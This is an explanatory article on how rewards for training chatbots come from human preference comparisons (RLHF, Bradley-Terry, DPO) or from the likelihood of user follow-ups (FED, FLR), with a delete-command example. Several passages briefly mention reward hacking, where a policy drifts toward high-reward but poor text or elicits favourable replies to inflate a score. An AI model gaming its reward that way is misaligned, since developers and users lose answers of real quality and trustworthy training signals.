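# Human Preference Labels and Conversational Likelihood as Rewards for Training Language Models

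## Two places to find a judgement on a chatbot's answer

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers turn one into a chatbot by training it first on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and then on examples and rewards that teach it to answer people. This later training needs a measure of how good an answer is. Arithmetic can be checked against an answer key, but an email to a landlord or a command for somebody's own database usually has no key, so the judgement has to come from people in some form. Developers can ask people to compare answers and build the measure from their choices, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They can also look for the judgement in the conversation itself, in what the user writes next or would probably write next.

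### How a model gives a text a probability

Language models work with tokens: words, fragments of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

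If the reply "Thanks, it worked" were three tokens long and the model gave those tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the whole reply would have a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04. This product shrinks quickly as a text gets longer. A text of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The log-probability of the short reply is −1.61 − 0.69 − 0.92 = −3.22. A log-probability is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means the text is more likely.

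A model can score text it did not write. Anyone who can run the model can give it a finished text and get the probabilities in a single pass. Nobody needs to have sent the text. It could be an angry reply to an answer that no user has seen yet.

The logarithm also matters for training. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) rewarded models according to how probable a reference answer became after written reasoning. On mathematics problems with short answers, the plain probability and its logarithm worked about equally well. On long free-form answers, the plain probability produced no progress because it was so close to zero that it gave almost no training signal, while the log-probability still worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers. But the log-probability is a sum over tokens, so longer texts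 carry more weight unless one divides by the number of tokens.

### Why predicting text is not enough

The first stage of training raises the log-probability of the texts in the training corpus. The resulting model continues a question as it would the opening of any other document. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only this first stage of training, with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and fragments of an encyclopaedia. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops. Fortune (2022) reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 could also continue a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with more requests of the same kind.

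Making a model larger does not fix this. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attribute the problem to a mismatch of objectives, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They trained versions of GPT-3 on human demonstrations and comparisons and called the result InstructGPT. Human judges preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These judges came from the same pool of contractors who had supplied the training data, which might have biased them, but a separate group who had supplied none of it preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

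The second problem is the corpus's content, which includes careless and mistaken text along with the good. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that toxic, biased or false passages distort the distribution a model learns. A model that predicted web text perfectly would reproduce its mistakes as often as they appear on the web.

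### A delete command with a piece missing

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to remove inactive accounts from a database table called `users`. Answer A recommends the command `DELETE FROM users WHERE status = 'inactive'`. Answer B is identical, except that its command is `DELETE FROM users`. The `WHERE` clause limits the deletion to inactive accounts. Without it, the command deletes every account in the table.

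The pair of commands comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had a language model damage good answers in several ways, including deleting an essential detail and smoothing the surrounding text to hide the gap. This kind of edit produces answers like B, which is fluent, friendly and slightly shorter than A. An experienced programmer would probably spot the fault immediately, but people who already know how to write the command have less reason to ask for it.

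The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reward $r(x, y)$ is the number that training is meant to increase. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-rewarded answers more probable. This doesn't require anyone to write out the right answer, but someone or something has to supply the reward.

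Developers usually subtract a charge for moving too far from the model they started with, which they call $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In Lambert's notation, slightly simplified, the aim becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. It measures how much more log-probability the current policy gives its own answers, on average, than the starting model did. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Suppose the starting model produces A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. With $\beta = 1$, an unchanged policy scores 0.60. Raising A to 80% scores 0.71, which is about the best available, but raising it to 100% scores only 0.49, because above about 80% the penalty grows faster than the reward.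 With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy gives A practically every time.

The penalty applies even when the policy becomes more reliable, because the reward is only an estimate of quality. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) explains that the penalty helps keep the policy from drifting into text that earns a high reward but is poor or unnatural, which researchers call reward hacking. However, the penalty works the same way whether the reward is good or bad. If B received the higher reward, perhaps because it is shorter and cleaner to read, the same procedure would make B more common.

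### The labeller and the user

In RLHF, the reward starts with the judgement of someone outside the conversation. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to rank their models' outputs for the same prompt. A labeller, who does not own the database and will not run the command, sees A and B together. Because the two answers differ in only one place, the missing condition is easier to notice. The labeller marks A as better, which yields a preference pair, and a separate reward model learns from many such pairs to predict what labellers would choose.

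Lambert notes that in standard RLHF, each episode consists of one prompt and one answer, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model wrote. Training therefore doesn't take into account what the user would have said next.

In real use, the conversation often continues after the model's answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of a conversation as a triple $(x, y, o)$, where $x$ is the history up to and including the user's request, $y$ is the model's answer, and $o$ is the user's next message, or follow-up. In one of its examples, a user runs code the model has written and reports an error. This user knows the result of running the code, which the labeller does not, but has seen only one answer and so can't compare it with another.

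Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted the feedback in such messages into five kinds, all of which could follow answer B. The user might repeat the request in other words ("I only want the inactive accounts gone"), point out the mistake and say how to fix it ("that needs a WHERE clause"), say only that the answer is wrong, ask whether the command touches the other accounts too, or say thanks. They checked 223 real conversations by hand and found 101 pieces of feedback, of which 37 were repetitions or rephrasings and only 9 were positive.

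A user's thanks after answer B would be an unreliable sign that the answer worked, since the user may not have run the command yet. Silence is even harder to interpret, because a user who copies the command and leaves may be satisfied or may be restoring a backup after the command did damage. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), which deals with signals such as copying and sharing, therefore models whether a user reacts at all separately from whether the answer satisfied them.

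### Answer likelihood, reply likelihood and extracted labels

Once follow-ups enter the picture, it becomes easy to mix up three things that one can compute from a conversation:

- the likelihood of the answer, $\log p(y \mid x)$;
- the likelihood of a reply given the answer, $\log p(o \mid x, y)$;
- a label that a person or a program extracts from a reply, such as "dissatisfied".

**The likelihood of the answer** measures how typical the answer is as a continuation of the request. It is a poor guide to quality, partly because the probability of a correct answer can be split among many wordings. In the delete example, suppose that after `DELETE FROM users` a model gives a probability of 0.9 to the word WHERE and 0.1 to ending the command. The user never named the column, so the condition could be written in many ways, such as by status, by a yes-or-no flag, or by the date of the last login.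 If the exact wording in answer A has a probability of 0.08 after WHERE, the command in A has a probability of 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072, against 0.1 for the one in B. The wrong command is therefore the most likely single text.

This measure is also weak in experiments. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) reports how often a score picks the better of two answers, averaged over eight benchmarks. Scoring answers by their own log-probability under Llama-3-8B-Instruct picked correctly 56.26% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Scoring them by the likelihood of replies, using the same model, reached 66.44%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, conclude that rewarding a model for confidence in its own output can sharpen what it already knows but adds no new information, and tends to end in reward hacking or a loss of variety.

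**The likelihood of a reply** is the probability that a language model assigns to a particular user reply after a given answer. Suppose the model gives the complaint "You didn't follow my instructions" a log-probability of −14 after answer A and −12 after answer B. That difference of 2 makes the complaint about seven times likelier after B, which counts against B. No user needs to have actually complained. Follow-up Likelihood as Reward (FLR), the method behind the 66.44%, scores an answer by how much likelier scripted positive replies are after it than scripted negative ones.

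Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, used the same quantity to train a predictor of human replies. Their model learned to raise the log-probability of what people really said next in everyday conversations. Its average on unseen dialogues rose from −3.56 to −1.72 with ordinary fine-tuning, and to −1.24 when the model also learned to reason before predicting. Its score did not depend on whether the replies were pleased or angry. This training changed the predictor and left the conversations as they were, whereas using the quantity as a reward for a chatbot keeps the predictor fixed and changes the chatbot's answers.

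**An extracted label** requires a reply that somebody wrote, and it discards the probabilities. The simplest extractor is a list of words. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), words such as "redo" and "incorrect" in the next message count −1, words such as "thanks" count up to +1, and the program shrinks the score if the user seems to have changed the subject. In *WildReward* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues had a language model sort follow-ups into five levels of satisfaction, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. They dropped the neutral level and trained a reward model on the rest. In a first sample of 10,000 follow-ups, about 82% expressed no opinion on the answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

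From here on, a conversational-likelihood reward means a reward computed from the probabilities a language model gives to text in a conversation, without preference labels, that depends at least partly on a reply. The likelihood of a reply given the answer qualifies. So does the hindsight log-ratio of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which is the change in an answer's log-probability when the user's next message is added to the model's input. The answer's likelihood by itself does not qualify, because it does not depend on how the user replied. Extracted labels do not qualify either. They draw on the same follow-ups, but they give the developer labels that can train a reward model, much as labels from contractors can. They fall between the two approaches, and evidence about them often bears on both.

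### What a comparison has to settle

A developer who wants more answers like A has to compare these sources on cost, data, values and measurement. The developer needs to know what it costs to have people judge pairs of answers and what it costs to run a language model over conversations. A labeller can judge any pair on request, while a follow-up exists only if somebody used the chatbot and wrote back, or if a script or a simulated user supplies one. A contractor with written instructions, a user in a hurry and a language model that predicts users may each judge answers by different standards, and the reward will reflect the standards of whichever one supplied it. Answer B has a fault that a reader can miss, that a user may discover a day later, and that a model scoring the replies may or may not pick up. A developer who sees the reward rise during training therefore also needs to know whether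 commands with the condition left out are becoming rarer.

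## How human comparisons are turned into a reward

A labeller who compares the two delete commands reports only that A is better than B, but training needs a number for every answer the policy might write, including answers nobody has compared. RLHF therefore fits a reward model to many such comparisons, then trains the policy on the reward model's scores under the KL penalty.

### Origins in games and simulated robots

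Before the method was applied to language, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Contractors read a short description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, and chose the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. A reward model learned from these choices while the program was still training, so the contractors kept receiving new clips. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula.

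Other researchers applied the method to translation and summaries, as Jiang and colleagues recount, and Ouyang and colleagues applied it to general requests in 2022 to train InstructGPT. To collect comparisons faster, they had each labeller rank between four and nine answers at a time, which produced between six and 36 pairs per ranking. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs for a prompt together.

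Their reward model was a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They removed the final layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, and trained the model to read a prompt and a complete answer and output a single number.

### From choices to scores

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

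$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

When two options have equal scores, each has a predicted probability of one half of being preferred. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer in a pair and $y_l$ the other one, training minimises the loss

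$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose four labellers compare the delete commands. Three prefer A, and the fourth prefers B. If the reward model gives both answers the same score, the total loss on these four labels is 2.77. If it scores A 3 points higher, the loss rises to 3.19, because the model is overconfident in A and the one label for B adds a large penalty. The loss is lowest, at 2.25, when the predicted probability that A is preferred matches the observed share of three quarters. This requires $e^{r(A)-r(B)}=3$, so the score gap is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

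A real reward model won't give exactly 1.10, because the same parameters have to fit tens of thousands of other comparisons. Sharing parameters also lets the model score new answers. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by splitting their labellers into five groups and training reward models on data from four of them. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by labellers in the fifth group. The labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

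If all four labellers choose A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. Christiano and colleagues modified the model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability then never exceeds 95%, and a single careless label can't add more than about 3.0 to the loss. Under this assumption, the three-to-one split gives a slightly larger gap of $\ln 3.5$, or 1.25, because random answers account for part of the disagreement.

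### What the policy is trained towards

The policy now has to maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the starting policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on a known solution to this problem. If the policy can take any distribution at all, the best one is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

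where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. One can check this by solving the formula for $r$ and putting the result back into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second is at its best, zero, only when $\pi=\pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the same formula as an update of beliefs, in which the starting policy is the prior and the reward supplies the evidence.

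For two answers, $Z(x)$ drops out of the odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}\times e^{(r(x,A)-r(x,B))/\beta}$$

With a gap of $\ln 3$ and $\beta=1$, the odds of A over B triple. With $\beta=0.1$, they rise by a factor of $3^{10}$, or 59,049. The table shows the share of A at the optimum for three starting policies.

| Share of A before training | Optimum with β = 1 | Optimum with β = 0.1 |
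|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82% | 99.999% |
| 50% | 75% | 99.998% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 99.8% |

Training moves the policy toward this optimum but in practice stops short of it. With a small $\beta$, the optimal policy almost always gives the answer that three of the four labellers preferred. A large $\beta$ can leave a preferred answer rare because the starting model seldom wrote it. Only the policy that starts at 50% and trains with $\beta=1$ matches the labellers' three-to-one split.

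Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, treat this mismatch as a defect. They show that it persists even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, and they call the extreme case, in which the minority's choice almost disappears, preference collapse. When they sampled pairs of answers from the starting models, the model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, possibly because the two differed in length. Their remedy changes the penalty so that it rewards variety and the optimum matches the reward model's split. With $\beta=1$ on Llama-2-7B, it reduced their measure of mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57. With $\beta=0.1$, it also lengthened the average answer from 131 tokens to between 207 and 256, depending on the setting.

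Whether a developer should want a model's answers to split in the same proportions as the labellers' preferences depends on the question. If 60% of people prefer coffee to tea, a chatbot that always suggests coffee ignores the other 40%. But nobody wants a quarter of a model's delete commands to omit the condition that limits what they delete just because one labeller in four overlooked the omission. Rafailov and colleagues make a similar point about misconceptions: a model should learn that half the population believes something false, but it should not assert the falsehood in half its answers on the subject.

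### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) follows from the formula for the optimum. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the policy itself into the reward model's loss:

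$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,/\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The fraction is the factor by which the policy has changed the starting model's odds of the preferred answer over the other. Each training step makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable. The step is larger when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. When the researchers left this weighting out, the model could degenerate. For the four labels on the delete commands, the loss is lowest when the expression in brackets equals $\ln 3$. With $\beta=0.1$, this again means multiplying the odds by 59,049. DPO needs no reward model and generates no answers during training, but its target is the same policy.

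DPO matched or outperformed RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Later studies reviewed by Xiao and colleagues found it weaker than training with a separate reward model. One explanation their review mentions is that DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, while a reward model can also score new answers that the policy writes during training.

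DPO has the same problem with unanimous labels. If all four labellers choose A, the loss keeps falling as B's probability approaches zero, and the KL penalty can't prevent this at any value of $\beta$. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes an alternative, IPO, as a response to this kind of overfitting. IPO maximises the probability of winning a comparison instead of a Bradley-Terry score. If the opposing answer is equally often A or B and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, IPO multiplies the odds of A by about 12 for the three-to-one split and by about 148 for a unanimous vote.

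### What comparisons leave undetermined

If the reward model added 5 points to both delete commands, it would predict the same choices. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt fit the comparisons equally well and lead to the same optimal policy. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. The offset doesn't matter when a policy chooses between answers to one prompt. But a score of 2 for an email and 1 for a delete command don't show that the email is better, because no labeller compared them. More data of the same kind would not help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can remain possible even with unlimited data.

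**Strength of feeling** is a more serious omission. The reward gap of 1.10 came entirely from one labeller in four disagreeing. It would have been the same whether the three who chose A found B slightly worse or disastrous. If every labeller prefers a friendlier greeting, the reward gap for the greeting is larger than the gap for the missing `WHERE` clause that one labeller overlooked.

The Bradley-Terry model gets around this by treating disagreement as noise. It assumes that people contradict each other more often when two answers are close in quality. That is reasonable if one person judges the same pair many times or if everyone shares the same standard, but it fails when people want different things. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that a population with no preference between two answers produces the same labels as one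 divided into two equally passionate camps, half for each answer. In some of the models they survey, collecting two comparisons from each person instead of one is enough to tell such populations apart. How long a labeller takes to decide can also indicate how strongly they feel.

Sometimes no set of scores fits the choices. For example, two thirds of labellers might prefer the first of three answers to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. The group's preferences then form a cycle, even though each labeller's own preferences may be consistent. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and so predicts an even split on every pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, in general, training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the observed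 choices, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. The result therefore depends partly on which answers the developer chose to compare.

### Labellers who judge by different standards

The fourth labeller may have missed the fault in B, or may have noticed it but valued brevity more. The reward model is trained only on the prompt, the answers and the choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity, instructions or mood.

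Siththaranjan and colleagues' main result is a proof that Bradley-Terry training in this situation ranks answers by their Borda count, given enough comparisons and a reward model free to give each answer any score. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often voters prefer it to another candidate, averaged over all the other candidates. Training produces this ranking because, at the minimum of the loss, each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its observed one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

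*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates this with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Across all five people, red wins 7 pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so the reward model scores red highest. Yet three of the five prefer blue to both red and green.

Small changes reverse this result. Without green, which nobody ranks first, blue beats red by three votes to two. The three people who prefer blue could also make it win by falsely placing green above red, which would give blue 6 wins, green 5 and red 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that labellers in RLHF can likewise have a reason to misreport what they think. Ordinary data processing can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce several labels on a pair to a single majority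 verdict before training, which replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule. This rule ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, so blue comes first with two. In the delete-command example, the same step records three votes out of four simply as a win for A, and the gap of 1.10 is lost.

How much this matters depends on why people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Borda ranking agrees with the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. In their example where the two rankings disagree, a chatbot serves college applicants, most of whom come from wealthier families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information, and the rest each gain 20 points. Including it raises the average benefit by 3.2 points,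 but 80% of the labels favor the answer without it, so the reward model scores the answer that includes it lower by $\ln 4$, or 1.39.

The researchers also found the effect in real data. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some labellers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The researchers tested reward models on pairs containing a safe answer and a harmful one that a chatbot had given in response to a manipulative prompt. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, and one trained on both kinds of label did so 25.1% of the time. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the bottom of that range. This cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

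*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) stresses that the Borda result holds only when the reward model can score every answer independently. Real reward models can't, because all their scores come from the same parameters. As a result, according to Halpern and colleagues, a model that computes its score as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer above another even when every labeller preferred the second. The Borda count never does this. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits Hollender and Kraiczy with a reweighted loss that restores agreement with unanimous labellers.

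Another objection is that the comparison with elections is inexact, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a policy can produce endless variants of an answer and changes during training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) takes this point from Dai and Fleisig. The difference probably makes the problem worse. If the starting model tends to write ten paraphrases of one answer, they take up more of the pool of opponents and can shift the scores of all the answers, much as green did for red and blue. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley-Terry loss can protect against such near-duplicates, though the developer then has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

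*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the single fitted reward as the taste of a "mythical user", and compares the average satisfaction it leads to with the best achievable. If users rate answers between 0 and 1 and choose an answer they like 0.1 more about 73% of the time, then any method that gets one comparison from each user can, in the worst case, reach only about a fifth of the achievable satisfaction. Nash learning from human feedback guarantees close to that fifth, which is the most any method can guarantee. It drops the single score and looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons against any other policy's. RLHF and DPO can do much worse, especially when a KL limit keeps the policy near its starting point. These worst cases were constructed for a proof, and real users may be far easier to satisfy.

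### People, written principles and automatic checks

The Bradley-Terry loss takes the same form whoever makes the comparison. A 2024 survey by Jiang and colleagues and a 2026 paper by Pukdee and colleagues both list AI systems alongside people as sources of labels. In Constitutional AI, a model compares answers for harmlessness using principles written by people, and later methods extended this to qualities such as honesty and conciseness. Developers have also chosen the better answer by rules of thumb, such as preferring a larger model's answer to a smaller one's, or the answer with more votes on a question-and-answer site.

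Written principles do not remove the need to settle disagreements. Halpern and colleagues observe that people have to agree on the principles, and that someone or something must decide what to do when principles conflict. An AI judge can also hide disagreement that human labels would reveal. If it gives the same verdict every time, the developer gets four votes out of four for A, and no finite reward gap fits those votes, however close the decision was. Recording the probability the judge gives to each choice would avoid this, but that probability reflects the judge's uncertainty, which may have little to do with how people are divided.

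The developer may not need human comparisons when a computer can check the result. A program could run both delete commands on a copy of the database and count the rows that remain. That test would reward A every time, even when a hurried labeller would have missed the difference. It would not show whether the answer should have told the user to make a backup first, or how much explanation to give. In 2026, Halpern and colleagues still describe human comparisons as the typical input for such judgements, because people can recognise a good answer far more easily than specify one in advance.

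## How the probability of a scripted reply is turned into a reward

A reward model learns from thousands of human choices between answers. Follow-up Likelihood as Reward (FLR) replaces those choices with replies that researchers wrote in advance, such as "That makes perfect sense!" and "That makes no sense!" It rewards an answer for making the positive replies more likely than the negative ones.

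### Imagined replies as a test for chatbots

Researchers first used this idea to test chatbots, because they wanted an automatic score that agreed with human ratings. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) measured how likely DialoGPT, a conversational model trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges, was to respond to a chatbot's message with remarks such as "Wow! Very interesting." or "That's really boring." For each of eighteen qualities, including interest, relevance and fluency, they wrote up to four positive remarks and between one and four negative ones. A message's score was the total log-probability of the positive remarks minus the total for the negative ones. They called the metric FED, short for fine-grained evaluation of dialog.

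Crowdworkers rated 124 conversations to test FED, 84 between a person and a chatbot and 40 between two people. FED's scores had a rank correlation with the workers' overall ratings of 0.209 for single messages and 0.443 for whole conversations, where 1 would mean an identical ordering and 0 no relation. The workers agreed with each other far more closely, with a correlation of about 0.82 between their individual ratings and the average rating for the same message.

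FED was best at measuring qualities that people comment on. The correlation was 0.408 for interest but only 0.133 for whether the chatbot had understood the conversation correctly. Mehri and Eskenazi traced this to Reddit, where posts vary a lot in how interesting they are but are mostly understandable. They also noticed that positive remarks carried less information than negative ones, since people may object to an irrelevant message but rarely praise a relevant one. They warned that a chatbot could earn artificially high scores by producing messages that tend to draw particular replies, and did not regard FED as a replacement for human evaluation.

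FED also had a technical flaw. It added up the log-probability of the whole conversation, including the earlier messages and the answer under test, so the conversation's length and resemblance to Reddit affected the score. De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood*, counted only the tokens of the scripted reply, given everything before it. They also tested FED's 63 remarks one at a time, using a conversational model called Blender. The likelihood of "Not really relevant here" correlated at 0.48 with the ratings of single messages, compared with 0.04 for "Wow! That's really cool!" The average correlation was 0.39 for negative remarks and 0.24 for positive ones.

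De Bruyn and colleagues therefore kept five remarks, all negative, among them "You're really boring" and "What are you trying to say?". Together, these had a correlation with the ratings of 0.51 for single messages and 0.69 for conversations, the best of thirteen metrics. But the researchers had picked the five for their agreement with those same ratings, so the method would probably do worse on new conversations.

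### The FLR formula

Zhang, Chong and colleagues turned this kind of score into a source of training data in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*. A policy in training produces far too many answers to collect real users' reactions to each one, so they used an existing chatbot model to simulate the user. They argue that such models were trained on conversations in which people tend to follow a helpful answer with approval and an unhelpful one with criticism, so the models should have learned this pattern.

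The 60 scripted replies cover three categories of helpfulness, with ten positive and ten negative replies in each. No category covers whether the answer is true. The replies about understanding include "That makes perfect sense!" and "That makes no sense!". Those about engagingness include "This is very interesting." and "That's not very interesting." Those about instruction-following include "You did a fantastic job following my instructions." and "You didn't adhere to my instructions."

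Let $M$ be the model standing in for the user, and let $F_t^+$ and $F_t^-$ be the positive and negative replies in category $t$. The score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ in that category is

$$s_t(x,y)=\frac{1}{|F_t^+|}\sum_{f\in F_t^+}\log p_M(f\mid x,y)\;-\;\frac{1}{|F_t^-|}\sum_{f\in F_t^-}\log p_M(f\mid x,y)$$

and the reward is the average of the three category scores. Each $\log p_M(f\mid x,y)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens, as if the user had sent that reply next.

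This example uses the two delete commands and a single reply on each side. The numbers are invented, on the assumption that the model detects the missing `WHERE` clause.

| Answer | "That makes perfect sense!" | "That makes no sense!" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (deletes inactive accounts) | −9.0 | −12.5 | 3.5 |
| B (deletes every account) | −9.4 | −11.9 | 2.5 |

After answer A, the pleased reply is $e^{3.5}$, or about 33, times as likely as the displeased one. After answer B, it is $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, times as likely, so A scores 1 point higher. Both replies are very improbable (a log-probability of −9 is about one in 8,100) because a user could express the same reaction in many other ways. This doesn't matter because the method uses only the differences between log-probabilities.

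### Training the stand-in to react

A chatbot model has learned mainly to write the assistant's side of a conversation, but FLR uses it to estimate how likely a user's reply is. In a second version of the method, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on feedback to answers and swapped the roles, so that the feedback appears where a chatbot normally writes its reply. The user first asks the model for a question or a task. The model's turn then contains the original prompt, the user's next turn contains the answer being tested, and the model's next turn contains the feedback.

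The feedback came from UltraFeedback, a dataset with 255,548 combinations of a prompt, an answer and a written critique. Outside evaluators wrote the critiques, so the researchers had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite them in the first person, as a user might phrase them. They trained on a random sample of 100,000 combinations.

Real conversations are another possible source. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes user simulators trained on 129,897 logged conversations. The researchers started from Gemma 3 models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so the models had no assistant habits to unlearn. Zhang and colleagues also considered using conversations with real users, but judged them too noisy and too expensive to clean.

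### A reply's base rate

Some replies are common after one kind of request and rare after another, whatever the quality of the answer. A reply's log-probability therefore has two parts:

$$\log p(f\mid x,y)=\log p(f\mid x)+\log\frac{p(f\mid x,y)}{p(f\mid x)}$$

The base rate $p(f\mid x)$ is the probability of the reply after this prompt, averaged over the answers the policy might write. The fraction is the factor by which this answer changes that probability.

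In the delete example, suppose the base rates are −9.2 for the pleased reply and −12.2 for the displeased one. They add 3.0 points to both A's score and B's. Subtracting one score from the other removes these points, leaving A at +0.5 and B at −0.5, so the base rates can't affect which answer scores higher.

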